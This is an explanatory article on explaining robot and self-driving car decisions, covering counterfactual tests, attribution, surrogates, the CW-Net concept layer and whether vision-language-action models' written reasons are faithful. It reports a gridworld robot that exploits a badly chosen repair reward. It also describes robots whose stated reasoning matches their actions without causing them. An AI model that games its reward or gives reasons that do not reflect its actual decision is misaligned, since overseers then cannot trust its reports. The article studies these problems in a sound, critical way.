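Elimelech and colleagues applied these ideas to a car in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator. The car scans the track with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a neural network controls its acceleration and steering. The researchers treated the network as a black box. They used a search program to find 32 layouts in which the car hit an obstacle. The track had the same shape in every layout, and there were eight layouts each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles.

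For each crash, the exhaustive method finds the smallest set of obstacles that still produces it. It does this by rerunning the drive with every combination of obstacles, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n obstacles.

The researchers let an explanation include only obstacles that the lidar had detected before the crash. An obstacle can affect the car's path only by changing what the lidar measures, so an undetected one can't have contributed to the crash. Without this rule, the search could return obstacles that the car never reached in the original run, because in a rerun the car may get past the original crash site and hit one of them.

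The rule also saves a lot of computing. For the layouts with 15 obstacles, the median was 1,152 runs, whereas testing all 15 would have taken 32,768 (2¹⁵). The median is halfway between 2⁸ and 2¹¹, so the car had apparently detected 8 and 11 obstacles in the two middle cases.

Someone also has to define what counts as the same crash. In one of the study's examples, the car still crashed after the researchers removed an obstacle, but it crashed differently, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash. Requiring an identical path would be too strict, because almost any change to the layout alters the path slightly, so almost no smaller set of obstacles would qualify. Elimelech and colleagues therefore leave the definition to the user. In their own tests, they counted two crashes as the same if the car hit the same obstacle.

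In the Tallinn collision, whether the bus counts as a cause depends heavily on how the failure is defined. If the failure is that a bus hit the robot, the bus is a but-for cause. If the failure is that the robot entered the crossing on red, the bus may well not be a cause, because the robot might have done the same with no bus nearby.

Because every additional obstacle doubles the number of runs, the researchers also tried a guided search. It first does 100, 200 or 300 trial runs, removing obstacles at random. From the trials that did not end in the original crash, it estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility. It then adds obstacles to a set, starting with those with the highest degree, until the crash happens again. An optional last step, minimisation, tests every subset of this set to see whether a smaller one is enough to cause the crash. The table gives the median number of runs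 and the median size of the explanations, with 200 trials for the guided searches.

| Obstacles | Exhaustive: runs | Exhaustive: size | Guided: runs | Guided: size | Guided and minimised: runs | Guided and minimised: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 2 | 205 | 5 | 237 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 2.5 | 206 | 6 | 342 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 3 | 207 | 7 | 335 | 3 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 3 | 207 | 7.5 | 399 | 3 |

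Even with 15 obstacles on the track, three were typically enough to cause the crash. With so few to look at, an engineer can form an idea of what the network does badly.

With minimisation, the guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, but it saved effort only when there were 12 or more obstacles. With 6, it took nearly four times as many runs as the exhaustive search. Elimelech and colleagues' claim that it required less effort is therefore too general. The number of trials also matters. With only 100, the guided search with minimisation took 177 runs for 9 obstacles, slightly fewer than the exhaustive search, but 1,261 for 15 obstacles, which is more. Skipping minimisation keeps the search short, but the explanation may then include most of the obstacles the car detected and so explain very little.

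### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and shifting it slightly may also prevent a crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers how far the obstacles have to move to prevent it.

They give an example in which obstacles 7, 8 and 9 were enough to reproduce a crash. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 would have avoided it, so all five had a degree of responsibility of 1, and a search guided by that measure could not tell which to try first. (Obstacles 0 and 5 are but-for causes that do not belong to the sufficient explanation. Presumably they influenced the car's path in the full scene, but the car reached the same crash when the other obstacles were gone as well.)

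The new measure is 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and alters the outcome. The values estimated from 200 random changes were 0.36, 0.38, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66 for obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The three highest belong to obstacles 7, 8 and 9, which make up the sufficient explanation. The estimated smallest change was about 0.11 units for obstacle 8 and about 1.78 for obstacle 0.

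In the invented robot, the signal reading only has to fall from 0.55 to just below 0.50, so d is about 0.05 and the measure is about 0.95. The camera and radar reports both have to change. If each change counts as a distance of 1, d is 2 and the measure for each report is 1/3. These values treat losing a sensor report as twenty times as large a change as a shift of 0.05 in the signal reading. No experiment can settle whether that ratio is right, and Yaacov and colleagues leave the choice of distance to the user.

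The researchers tested the measure on 1,500 crashes, spread over 15 types of track in two simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles each. The search consistently needed fewer runs with the new ranking than with the old one. Many crashes had several sufficient explanations, and the researchers also scored how early each ranking listed all the obstacles in each explanation. The new ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles, and tied to two decimal places in the other. A poor ranking makes the search longer but doesn't make the final explanation wrong, because the search checks each candidate by rerunning the drive.

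Both car studies assume that the same layout always produces the same drive. A policy that draws its actions at random breaks this assumption. Suppose the robot crosses in 90 per cent of reruns with the billboard lit and in 60 per cent with it dark. The lit billboard made crossing more likely, but these figures don't show whether the robot would have waited that evening if the billboard had been dark.

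### Robots whose decision structure is explicit

If engineers wrote the decision structure themselves, they can build a causal model directly from it. One example is a behaviour tree, a common way of programming robots. Its end points either check a condition or carry out an action, and the nodes above them control the order. A sequence node runs its branches from left to right until one fails, and a fallback node runs them until one succeeds. A delivery robot might have a fallback node with two branches. The first is a sequence that checks whether the signal is green, checks whether the road is clear, and then crosses. The second makes the robot wait. If either check fails, the sequence fails and the robot waits.

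*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a program that turns a behaviour tree into a causal model. The model has variables for whether each node ran, whether it succeeded and which action it chose. Engineers add what they know about the surroundings, for example that a distracted user takes longer to answer. When a user asks "why A and not B?", the program changes the variables that could have influenced A, one at a time. If no single change produces B, it tries pairs, and then larger sets up to a limit.

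In one example, a robot gives people memory exercises and ends a session instead of repeating the sequence of symbols. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated it.

Once the program finds an explanation of a given size, it doesn't try larger combinations, so it can miss overdetermined causes. For the robot with two sensors, it would find that changing either the signal reading or the combined estimate that the road looks empty makes the robot wait. It would then stop without trying to change the camera and radar readings together. The user could still find their role by asking a follow-up question, "why did the road look empty?", which the method allows.

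To test the program, Love and colleagues changed one variable at the start of a run, found the first point at which the robot behaved differently, and asked the program to explain the difference. In 1,800 comparisons using randomly generated trees, the behaviour differed 687 times, and the explanation included the changed variable every time. The same was true in all 196 cases where the memory-exercise robot behaved differently, and no answer took longer than 1.3 seconds.

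The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because one answer could contain up to 37 explanations and only one had to name the right variable. The simulated users also followed rules that matched the researchers' causal model, so the test shows only that the search works when the model is correct. As Love and colleagues point out, if an engineer leaves a link out of the model, the causes behind that link won't appear in the answers.

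The program can also handle a behaviour tree with a learned component, such as a network that classifies the signal, because it only has to run each node with different inputs. Each node must always give the same output for the same input. The program could then report that the robot crossed because the network returned "green", but this would not explain why the network returned "green".

A Markov decision process is another explicit structure. It lists the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for doing so. A planner computes how good each state is from the equation

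V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. It then picks the action with the best expected result.

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) use this calculation as the causal model in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, so they can test rewards and probabilities as well as features of the situation. In their example, a robot on a grid turns left at a fork. The rewards for reaching the four goals are 80, −50, −40 and 100. The rewards for the first and third goals were causes of the turn, because some other value between −100 and 100 would have changed the robot's decision. With a wider range, other rewards might have been causes too.

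In another version, a repair earned the robot 2 points instead of costing it 1. Only the reward for the third goal was then a cause of the robot's decision. The robot had an incentive to keep getting repaired for points, so it would never have visited the first goal, whatever the reward there. The causal analysis thus pointed to a badly chosen reward for repairs.

In a separate experiment, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car and ranked seven explanations of each manoeuvre. They preferred causal explanations to those from older methods that used the same type of information. One older method's explanation was that the car had moved to the right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The type of information also mattered, as participants ranked an older method's explanation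 that cited the situation above causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. However, people's preferences are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Only part of this applies to a learned policy. An investigator can test features of the situation by running the policy in altered states. Rewards are harder to test because a trained network keeps its weights until engineers retrain it, whereas a planner can recalculate its choices as soon as someone changes a reward.

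*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method for systems whose internal structure cannot be read. It uses recordings of a vehicle to work out how often each action follows each kind of situation. From these frequencies, it calculates how likely the vehicle is to fulfil a purpose that a person has listed in advance, such as avoiding collisions. An explanation might be that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid a collision. Because the method does not rerun the decision, this explanation describes a pattern in the car's behaviour and does not establish what caused a particular stop.

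### Testing the reasons given in Tallinn

If each of Aaviksoo's five reasons (darkness, the billboard, the alignment of the signals, the light sensor and the empty road) is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, few enough for Starship's engineers to test them all. The hard part would be producing realistic inputs for each combination.

An engineer could edit the billboard out of a stored camera image. However, the billboard's light would remain on the street and perhaps on the traffic light, and a network may react to traces of the editing. Researchers who study image classifiers often use black as the neutral value for a pixel. Here, that would put a black rectangle behind the traffic light, a sight the robot has probably never encountered. Returning to the junction with the billboard switched off avoids these problems, but the weather and traffic will be different.

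The features also depend on one another. Elimelech and colleagues could remove one obstacle without moving the others, but turning night into day would also change how bright the billboard looks, how the signals stand out and probably how many cars are on the road. If the engineer changes only the brightness of the image, they may learn little about how the policy behaves in real daylight.

Changing the inputs can show only whether the policy would have made the robot wait. Finding out whether the bus would have missed the robot also requires a trustworthy simulator.

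Even in the invented robot, the choice of alternative can change the explanation. With a neutral signal reading of 0, every sufficient explanation included the signal. But one could reasonably argue that an unknown signal should count as 0.5. The camera report alone then gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.70, which is enough for the robot to cross, so it becomes a sufficient explanation without the misread signal.

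The investigator also decides which variables to test. Elimelech and colleagues kept the shape and width of the track fixed, so none of their explanations could name a narrow track as a cause. According to Nashed and colleagues, which variables to treat as possible causes and which as background is a design choice. The invented robot would have waited if its threshold had been 0.75 instead of 0.70, so the threshold has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as the signal reading. An investigator who tested only features of the street would miss the threshold's role.

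## Reading an explanation from the learned policy

A counterfactual test uses only the policy's inputs and outputs. Someone who has the weights can also compute an explanation from the numbers inside the policy, or train a simpler program to copy the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining policies trained by reinforcement learning, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of actions or a single action. After an accident, people usually ask about a single action, but an explanation of the whole policy may contain the answer.

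### Crediting the inputs

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. For a camera image, engineers often display the result as a saliency map, a copy of the image that highlights the areas that most influenced the action.

There are two common ways to compute such a map. One takes the derivative of the action's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes as that pixel brightens. The other covers or blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. The two maps can differ if, for example, the score for "go" rises with the brightness of the green lamp up to a certain level and then stays flat. When the lamp is brighter than that, a slight change in brightness doesn't affect the score, so the first method doesn't highlight the lamp. The second method does, because covering the lamp lowers the score.

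A derivative may also reveal little about the particular event. For the invented robot, the derivative with respect to the signal reading is 0.6 whatever the reading is, so it would have been the same on a night when the robot read the signal correctly.

Many attribution methods explain a decision by comparing it with a baseline, a set of reference values for the inputs. If the policy adds up weighted inputs, as the invented robot's does, each input's credit is its weight × (value − baseline value). On the night in question, the signal reading was 0.55, the road looked empty and the score was 0.73.

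| Baseline | Baseline score | Credit to signal | Credit to road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 0, busy road | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Signal 0.2, empty road | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Signal 1, busy road | 0.60 | −0.27 | 0.40 |

In every row, the two credits correctly add up to the difference between 0.73 and the baseline score. But the road gets more credit than the signal in the first row and none in the second, and in the third row the signal counts against crossing.

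Each baseline corresponds to a different contrastive question. The first row compares that night with a clear red light and a busy road. The second compares it with the same empty road and a signal reading of 0.2, which isolates the effect of the misreading. The road contributes nothing there because it is empty in both cases. The third row is for someone asking why the robot crossed that night when it refuses to cross a busy road on a clear green. A statement such as "the road contributed 0.40" is therefore incomplete without the baseline, and a company could choose the baseline that makes its own component look best.

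Choosing a baseline is harder for a camera image. An all-black image, a blurred copy and an average street scene are all possible baselines, but none of them clearly represents "no information". An all-black image, for example, may be informative for a robot that works at night.

### When the inputs interact

Many policies don't simply add up their inputs, and the effect of one input may then depend on the values of the others. Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a joint gain, deal with this by switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averaging over every possible order. The credit for input i is

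φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the policy's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. For a policy that only adds weighted inputs, this gives the same credits as the table.

The version of the invented robot with a camera and a radar treats the road as empty if either sensor reports an empty road. The baseline is a signal reading of 0 and no report from either sensor. Whichever sensor comes first in the order adds 0.40 to the score, and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.20 on average. The street and the score are the same as before, and the signal still gets 0.33, but it now ranks first instead of second because two inputs share the road's credit.

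An investigator can also apply the method to the decision itself, counting "cross" as 1 and "wait" as 0. For the robot with two sensors, the signal then gets 2/3 and each sensor gets 1/6. For the original robot, with the baseline from the first row of the table, the signal and the road get 1/2 each. The mathematics does not determine whether the score or the decision is the right thing to explain.

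Calculating exact Shapley values requires the policy's output for every combination of inputs. If an engineer divides a camera image into just 20 patches, there are 2²⁰ combinations, which means more than a million runs of the policy. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Saulières notes that SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, is one of several methods that researchers adopted from work on classifiers.

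### The same credits for different behaviour

Even an exact attribution can fail to answer the question that matters after an accident. A second robot could work like the original except that its signal reading adds nothing to the score when the reading is below 0.10 and a fixed 0.33 when it is 0.10 or higher.

| | Original robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Score that night (signal 0.55, empty road) | 0.73, crosses | 0.73, crosses |
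| Credit to signal, baseline 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Credit to road, baseline busy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score with a signal reading of 0.20 | 0.52, waits | 0.73, crosses |

Both robots get identical credits, but correcting the signal reading to 0.20 would have stopped only the original one. An engineer who improved the perception software because the signal had "contributed 0.33" would fix that robot and leave the other dangerous. Shapley values don't solve this problem, because with this baseline any method that credits each term of a sum separately and makes the credits add up to the total must give both robots the same numbers.

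A baseline reading of 0.20 would have exposed the difference, because the second robot's signal would then have received no credit. But an engineer who knows to compare with 0.20 can answer the question directly by running the policy once with that reading.

Saliency maps have another weakness: they show which pixels affected the score but not why, so the viewer has to interpret them. If a map highlights the area around a traffic light, the policy may have responded to the colour of the lamp, its brightness or the glow of a billboard behind it. An engineer working on the Tallinn robot would need to know which. The engineer can use the map to decide where to look, then recolour the lamp or darken the billboard in the stored image and run the policy again.

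Attributions also cover only the present moment. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that attributions may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the system's long-term objective or how the system expects to deal with the consequences. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) trace the problem to a difference between classifying and acting. A classifier can treat each image separately, but a robot's actions affect the situations it faces next. For example, a robot may roll to the kerb so that it can cross ten seconds later, and highlighted pixels don't show that reason.

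### What the policy expected to gain

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with its 37th move in their second game. According to Dazeley and colleagues, the DeepMind researcher David Silver reportedly had no insight into the move until he looked at the program's calculations. Some robots also calculate how well each action is likely to turn out, and an investigator can read those estimates.

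In reinforcement learning, the usual estimate is the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. Many methods choose the action with the highest Q-value, so the short answer to "why A rather than B?" is that A had the higher Q-value. That answer is not very helpful. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that goes left because the Q-value for left is −0.181. That may well be the highest available value, but people can't interpret it unless they know how the engineers scored the task.

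Reward decomposition splits the number into parts. If the reward is a sum of separate items, engineers can train a separate estimate for each, so that

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a).

The investigator then compares two actions item by item. Take the delivery robot whose reward was 10 points for arriving, −1,000 for a collision and −0.01 for every second of delay. At a crossing, its invented estimates for the rest of the trip are:

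| Part of the reward | Cross now | Wait a minute | Advantage of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Collision | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Delay | −3.0 | −3.6 | +0.6 |
| Total | 5.8 | 5.4 | +0.4 |

The robot crosses because saving a minute is worth 0.6 points, while the extra risk of a collision costs only 0.2. That extra risk is 0.2 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. With the same estimates, the robot would have preferred to wait if the penalty for a collision had been more than 3,000 points. The decomposition thus leads the investigator from a single decision to a number that an engineer chose. (A policy retrained with the higher penalty might arrive at different estimates.)

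The estimates may also be wrong. If the robot misread a red light as green, it would have underestimated the risk of crossing, and the table would show the error but not its cause. An investigator would see only that the collision row looks too favourable for a red light. This would still show that the robot did not accept a high estimated risk of collision to avoid a short delay.

Not every policy has Q-values to decompose. A policy that learned from demonstrations may never have received a reward. Some reinforcement learning methods train both a policy, which selects actions, and a value function, which estimates expected future reward. The value function helped shape the policy during training, but it did not select the action at the crossing, so decomposing it gives indirect evidence at best. Cruz and colleagues also note that an early decomposition method, drQ, was meant for specialists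 rather than the people who use a robot.

### The chance of success as a reason

For those users, Cruz and colleagues propose a more familiar quantity. The robot might report that it went left because this gave it a 73.6 per cent chance of reaching the goal. They describe three ways to obtain such a figure:

- **From memory.** During training, the robot counts how often it takes each action in each situation, and how many of those occasions belong to a successful attempt. The chance of success is the second count divided by the first. If it crossed 1,000 times under certain conditions and 980 of those trips succeeded, the figure is 98 per cent.
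- **By learning.** The robot learns a separate estimate of success alongside its Q-values, which takes less memory than storing every step of an attempt.
- **By introspection.** The robot calculates the figure directly from the Q-value using a logarithmic formula, so it needs no additional record.

The memory method served as the standard for judging the other two. Both came close to it in simulated tests on two versions of a navigation task and a task of sorting objects from camera images. However, the standard has a bias because its counts include the robot's first clumsy attempts, which may make an action look less promising than it is for the fully trained policy.

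A bigger problem is that the robot in these experiments learns and acts on Q-values, so an explanation based on the chance of success can leave out the reason for its decision. In the table above, the robot has a 98 per cent chance of arriving whether it crosses or waits. A user who asked why it did not wait would hear that both actions were equally likely to succeed, when the reason was the delay. The explanation works best when the reward measures little besides success.

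### A simpler copy of the policy

Another approach is to build a second, readable policy, called a surrogate, that imitates the first. Engineers run the original policy in many situations, record what it does, and fit a simple model to the recordings. Of the papers that Saulières lists, 34 build surrogates, and half of those use decision trees, which reach an action through a series of yes-or-no questions.

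A good surrogate for the invented robot is a decision tree that checks whether the road is empty and, if so, whether the signal reading is at least 0.50. The robot crosses if both are true. The tree chooses the same action as the original policy in every case and is easier to read than the formula.

Suppose an engineer wants an even simpler tree, with the single question "is the road empty?", and tests it on 1,000 recorded moments at crossings. The road is busy in 500 of them, empty with a signal reading of 0.50 or more in 450, and empty with a lower reading in 50. The tree agrees with the policy 950 times, or 95 per cent.

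It also gives the wrong explanation of the accident, which is that the robot crossed because the road was empty and the signal had nothing to do with it. The tree gives the right action for that night, so checking that one decision would not reveal the mistake. All 50 disagreements come from moments when the real robot waited at an empty road because of the signal. Those cases matter for a collision on red, but they are too rare to lower the overall score much.

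An investigator should therefore check how well the surrogate agrees with the policy both overall and in situations like the disputed one. Some methods build the surrogate only from such situations. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the policy's outputs for slightly altered versions of a single input. This helps, but someone still has to decide which alterations count as slight. A model that fits well near a signal reading of 0.55 may also be useless at 0.20.

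Engineers can avoid differences between a policy and its copy by making the policy itself readable. Saulières counts 54 works that do this, with policies written as rules, trees, equations or short programs. The largest group, with 20 works, uses hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy selects a subtask such as "cross the street" and a low-level policy carries it out. An investigator could at least see which subtask the robot had selected. But researchers originally developed this structure to improve performance, and only 12 of the 20 works focus on making the policy interpretable.

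For rules to be readable, their inputs must be readable too. A decision tree that tests whether pixel 48,213 is brighter than 0.37 is no easier to understand than a neural network. Before a robot can follow rules about signals and traffic, another component has to detect the signals and traffic in the camera image.

### A network that decides through named concepts

The concept-wrapper network (CW-Net) combines such a component with an existing neural network. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) introduced it in a preprint from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a self-driving car company. The work appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

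A planner in such a car turns camera and lidar data into an internal summary of the scene, then produces a trajectory for the car to follow. CW-Net sits between these two stages and works in four steps.

1. The existing network processes the sensor data and produces its internal summary, a long list of numbers without labels.
2. A classifier turns the summary into values for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
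3. The final stage of the planner uses these values to score the possible trajectories.
4. The car follows the chosen trajectory, and a display shows the concept values at the same time.

CW-Net differs from a post-hoc explanation because the concept values affect the choice of trajectory in the third step, and so help produce the decision. The invented robot has the same structure, with "signal looks green" and "road looks empty" as its concepts.

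But adding the concept layer makes the network slightly different from the original. The researchers trained CW-Net to imitate the existing planner's driving decisions, and Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1 per cent in comparisons with leading planners. The concepts can therefore be faithful for a car that drives with CW-Net. If an investigator added it after an accident to explain a planner that had driven without it, it would be another surrogate and could likewise choose the right action for the wrong reason.

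### The traffic cone

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety operator assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed a high value for a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov describes this as the planner "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its training data.

Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, so the cone was not a but-for cause. This doesn't quite rule it out as a cause, since the stop may have been overdetermined. The case for the imaginary vehicle rests instead on CW-Net's design, in which the final stage uses the concept values. The most direct check would be to set the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the car drives on.

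Even then, nobody would know what in the scene had made the network detect a vehicle. It might have been a shadow, a kerb or some combination of features that had often accompanied stopped cars in the training data. The explanation is still progress for an engineer, who can now stop studying cones and investigate the mistaken vehicle detection. For the invented robot, a concept display would likewise show a signal reading of 0.55 but not why a red light had produced it.

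### The cyclist and the back-up brake

The second case is more worrying because the car appeared to do the right thing. It consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, so the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car each time.

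MIT News attributes this to a model that wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* is more exact, reporting that the perception software did detect the cyclist, but engineers had not configured the experimental planner to use information about cyclists. Tomov also writes that the car detected the cyclist properly. The fault therefore lay in how the connection between the two components was configured, since each was working as it had been set up to.

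The low concept value alone could not establish this, because it might have meant either that the planner ignored the cyclist or that the classifier was bad at recognising cyclists in the planner's internal summary. In this case the two possibilities were connected, because if the planner never receives information about cyclists, its summary contains little for a classifier to find. The Czech news portal volny.centrum.cz reports that the bicycle concept was among the less accurate ones and that this itself pointed to the problem. The researchers still had to examine the braking system to learn what had stopped the car, and a log of overrides is better evidence of that than any reading of the network.

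### The pick-up zone

Volny.centrum.cz also describes a car that kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone. The value for "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car relative to the parked vehicles, the value fell and the car drove on. The site concludes that the explanation showed the driver a feature the model actually used.

The driver's change of position was a rough counterfactual test, and it supports that conclusion. But it also changed the car's distance from the kerb, its angle and its view of the road, any of which might have made the difference.

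The display may also show a high concept value that had no effect on what the car did. The concept layer only influences how the planner scores the candidate trajectories, so if every candidate includes braking, the car will brake whatever the concept values are. Before relying on a concept value, an investigator should therefore check that the candidates included one in which the car drove on.

### Whether the concepts help people

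The Rundown also reports two online studies of whether the display helps people predict what a car will do. One had 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and the other had 99 people who had passed attention checks. In the larger study, people predicted the car's behaviour better with concept explanations than with information about its speed and steering, including in surprising situations.

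Asking people to predict the car's behavior is a stricter test of an explanation than asking which explanation they prefer, but it does not establish that the explanation is faithful. The operator who blamed the traffic cone could have predicted every stop correctly until someone took the cone away. Speed and steering are also a weak comparison, because they describe what the car is doing, not why. A comparison between CW-Net and a plausible post-hoc explanation that uses the same words would be needed to test whether it matters that the concepts take part in the decision.

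The larger study used recordings of a human-driven car on public roads in Las Vegas, which also limits the results. The researchers did not show that the display prevents accidents. According to The Rundown, they describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, which could distract them in traffic. Motional also has a commercial interest. According to Volny.centrum.cz, several authors had ties to the company, and they declared a patent application.

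### What a concept layer costs

CW-Net needed 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts. Smaller companies may not have that much data, and a delivery robot would need different concepts from a car. Engineers also have to choose the concepts in advance, and the display can't show a reason that isn't among them. If a robot's concepts include "signal looks green" but nothing about light sources behind the signal, a billboard there can still affect the robot's decision by raising the value for green. The log would then show a high value for green, and an investigator who trusted it might never ask about the billboard.

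A concept's value may also not measure what its name suggests. The final stage uses only the numbers. Suppose that "close to cyclist" also rises slightly on wet roads, because the training scenes contained few cyclists in dry weather. The final stage might learn to slow down for this small rise, and the display would then show a cyclist as the reason for slowing when the real reason was rain. Engineers can look for such errors by comparing each concept with labelled scenes, but those scenes have to include the unusual conditions in which accidents tend to happen.

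The layer also has to be in place before the accident, and the robot has to record the layer's values. If the Tallinn robot had had such a layer, Starship's engineers could have checked directly whether the policy had taken the empty road into account, which Aaviksoo could only suggest. They can still compute attributions or fit a surrogate afterwards if they kept the policy's weights and the camera images.

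## Judging the robot's own stated reasons

Some robots write out their reasons in ordinary sentences before they act. An investigator who finds "the light is green, so I will cross" in the log may accept it as the explanation without checking whether the green light led the robot to cross.

Robots of this kind run vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers take a network trained on a huge collection of images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A reasoning VLA model first generates text about the scene and the next step, then uses that text as one of its inputs when generating the movement. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to put soup and butter in a basket. The robot writes that it will pick up the soup first, but it may then grasp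 the cream cheese.

A VLA model can make little use of the text it writes before a movement, because the network usually also receives the camera images and can work out the movement from them. The text still seems more trustworthy than a post-hoc explanation, since the network receives it before the robot moves. In a car with CW-Net, by contrast, the decision passes through the concept values.

### Useful, consistent and faithful reasons

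Suppose a robot writes "the light is red, so I will wait", and then waits. The reasoning is useful if the robot performs better when it writes such text than when it doesn't. The reasoning is consistent if the robot does what it wrote it would do, and faithful only if the robot waited because of the red light. If the robot waited because a car was coming, the reasoning is consistent but not faithful.

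Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that developers have mostly trained for usefulness, and that those who considered faithfulness usually settled for consistency between text and action. Usefulness and consistency are easy to measure, by counting successful trips or comparing a sentence with a movement, but testing for faithfulness requires an intervention.

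### Overwriting a reason

The intervention is a counterfactual test that changes the text. The investigator lets the robot write its reasoning, replaces part of it, and has the policy generate the movement from the same images. In Foutter and colleagues' example, a car writes that it will keep its lane. If the investigator changes this to "turn right", the planned path should turn right.

A change in the path is not enough by itself, because a network may react to any unfamiliar wording. A careful test therefore has several steps:

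1. Put the robot's own text back unchanged. If the movement changes, the editing procedure is at fault.
2. Reword the text without changing its meaning, and measure how much the movement changes.
3. Change the meaning, and see whether the movement changes more than it did after the rewording.
4. Check that it changed in the direction the new text calls for.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, also blank the cameras and record how far the planned path moves. For each policy, they express the effect of a new sentence as a percentage of that distance, so a sentence that moves the path a fifth as far has an effect of 20 per cent.

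### How the action can bypass the text

Consistency between a robot's statements and its actions proves little about why it acted. Suppose the invented robot at the crossing sends its score both to its wheels and to a program that writes sentences. If the score is 0.70 or more, the wheels turn and the program writes "the light is green, so I am crossing". Otherwise the robot stays put and the program writes that it is waiting. The sentence matches the movement every time. But if an investigator changes "crossing" to "waiting", the wheels still turn, because no connection runs from the sentence to the wheels. The sentence also doesn't mention the empty road, which contributed to the decision.

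In a VLA model the connection exists, but the network may hardly use it. Let o be the observation, z₁ a description of the scene, z₂ a justification, z₃ the chosen manoeuvre and a the action. The policy generates the action with probability

π(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o).

Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition of faithfulness requires the whole process to have the form

p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃).

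Here the observation o appears only in the first factor, so it can affect the action only through the text. The actual policy takes both o and the text as input when choosing an action, and training may teach the network to rely almost entirely on o. Ordinary training provides no signal to correct this if the text and the action are both good.

No real car could meet the strict definition, since "keep lane" doesn't specify how sharply to steer in a bend. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, add that one sentence usually covers many short movements and is only weakly tied to the one the robot needs now. They replace the sentences with lists of numbers that the network never turns into text. Their robots completed more subtasks than a leading VLA model, but an investigator would have no written reasoning to read. A more practical standard is that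 the text should determine which manoeuvre the robot chooses, while the images supply the details. The overwriting test can check whether a robot meets this standard.

### Cars whose text matches and cars whose text matters

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared models' text with their actions in simulated driving, then overwrote the text. A model called ORION looked best in the comparison. Its text agreed with its speed 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard.

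The overwriting test gave a very different result. The researchers took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road, which shortened the predicted path at 81.9 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had practically the same effect (81.4 per cent and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original text. ORION's text therefore influenced the predicted path, but not through its meaning. The text and the speed matched because both depended on the same images.

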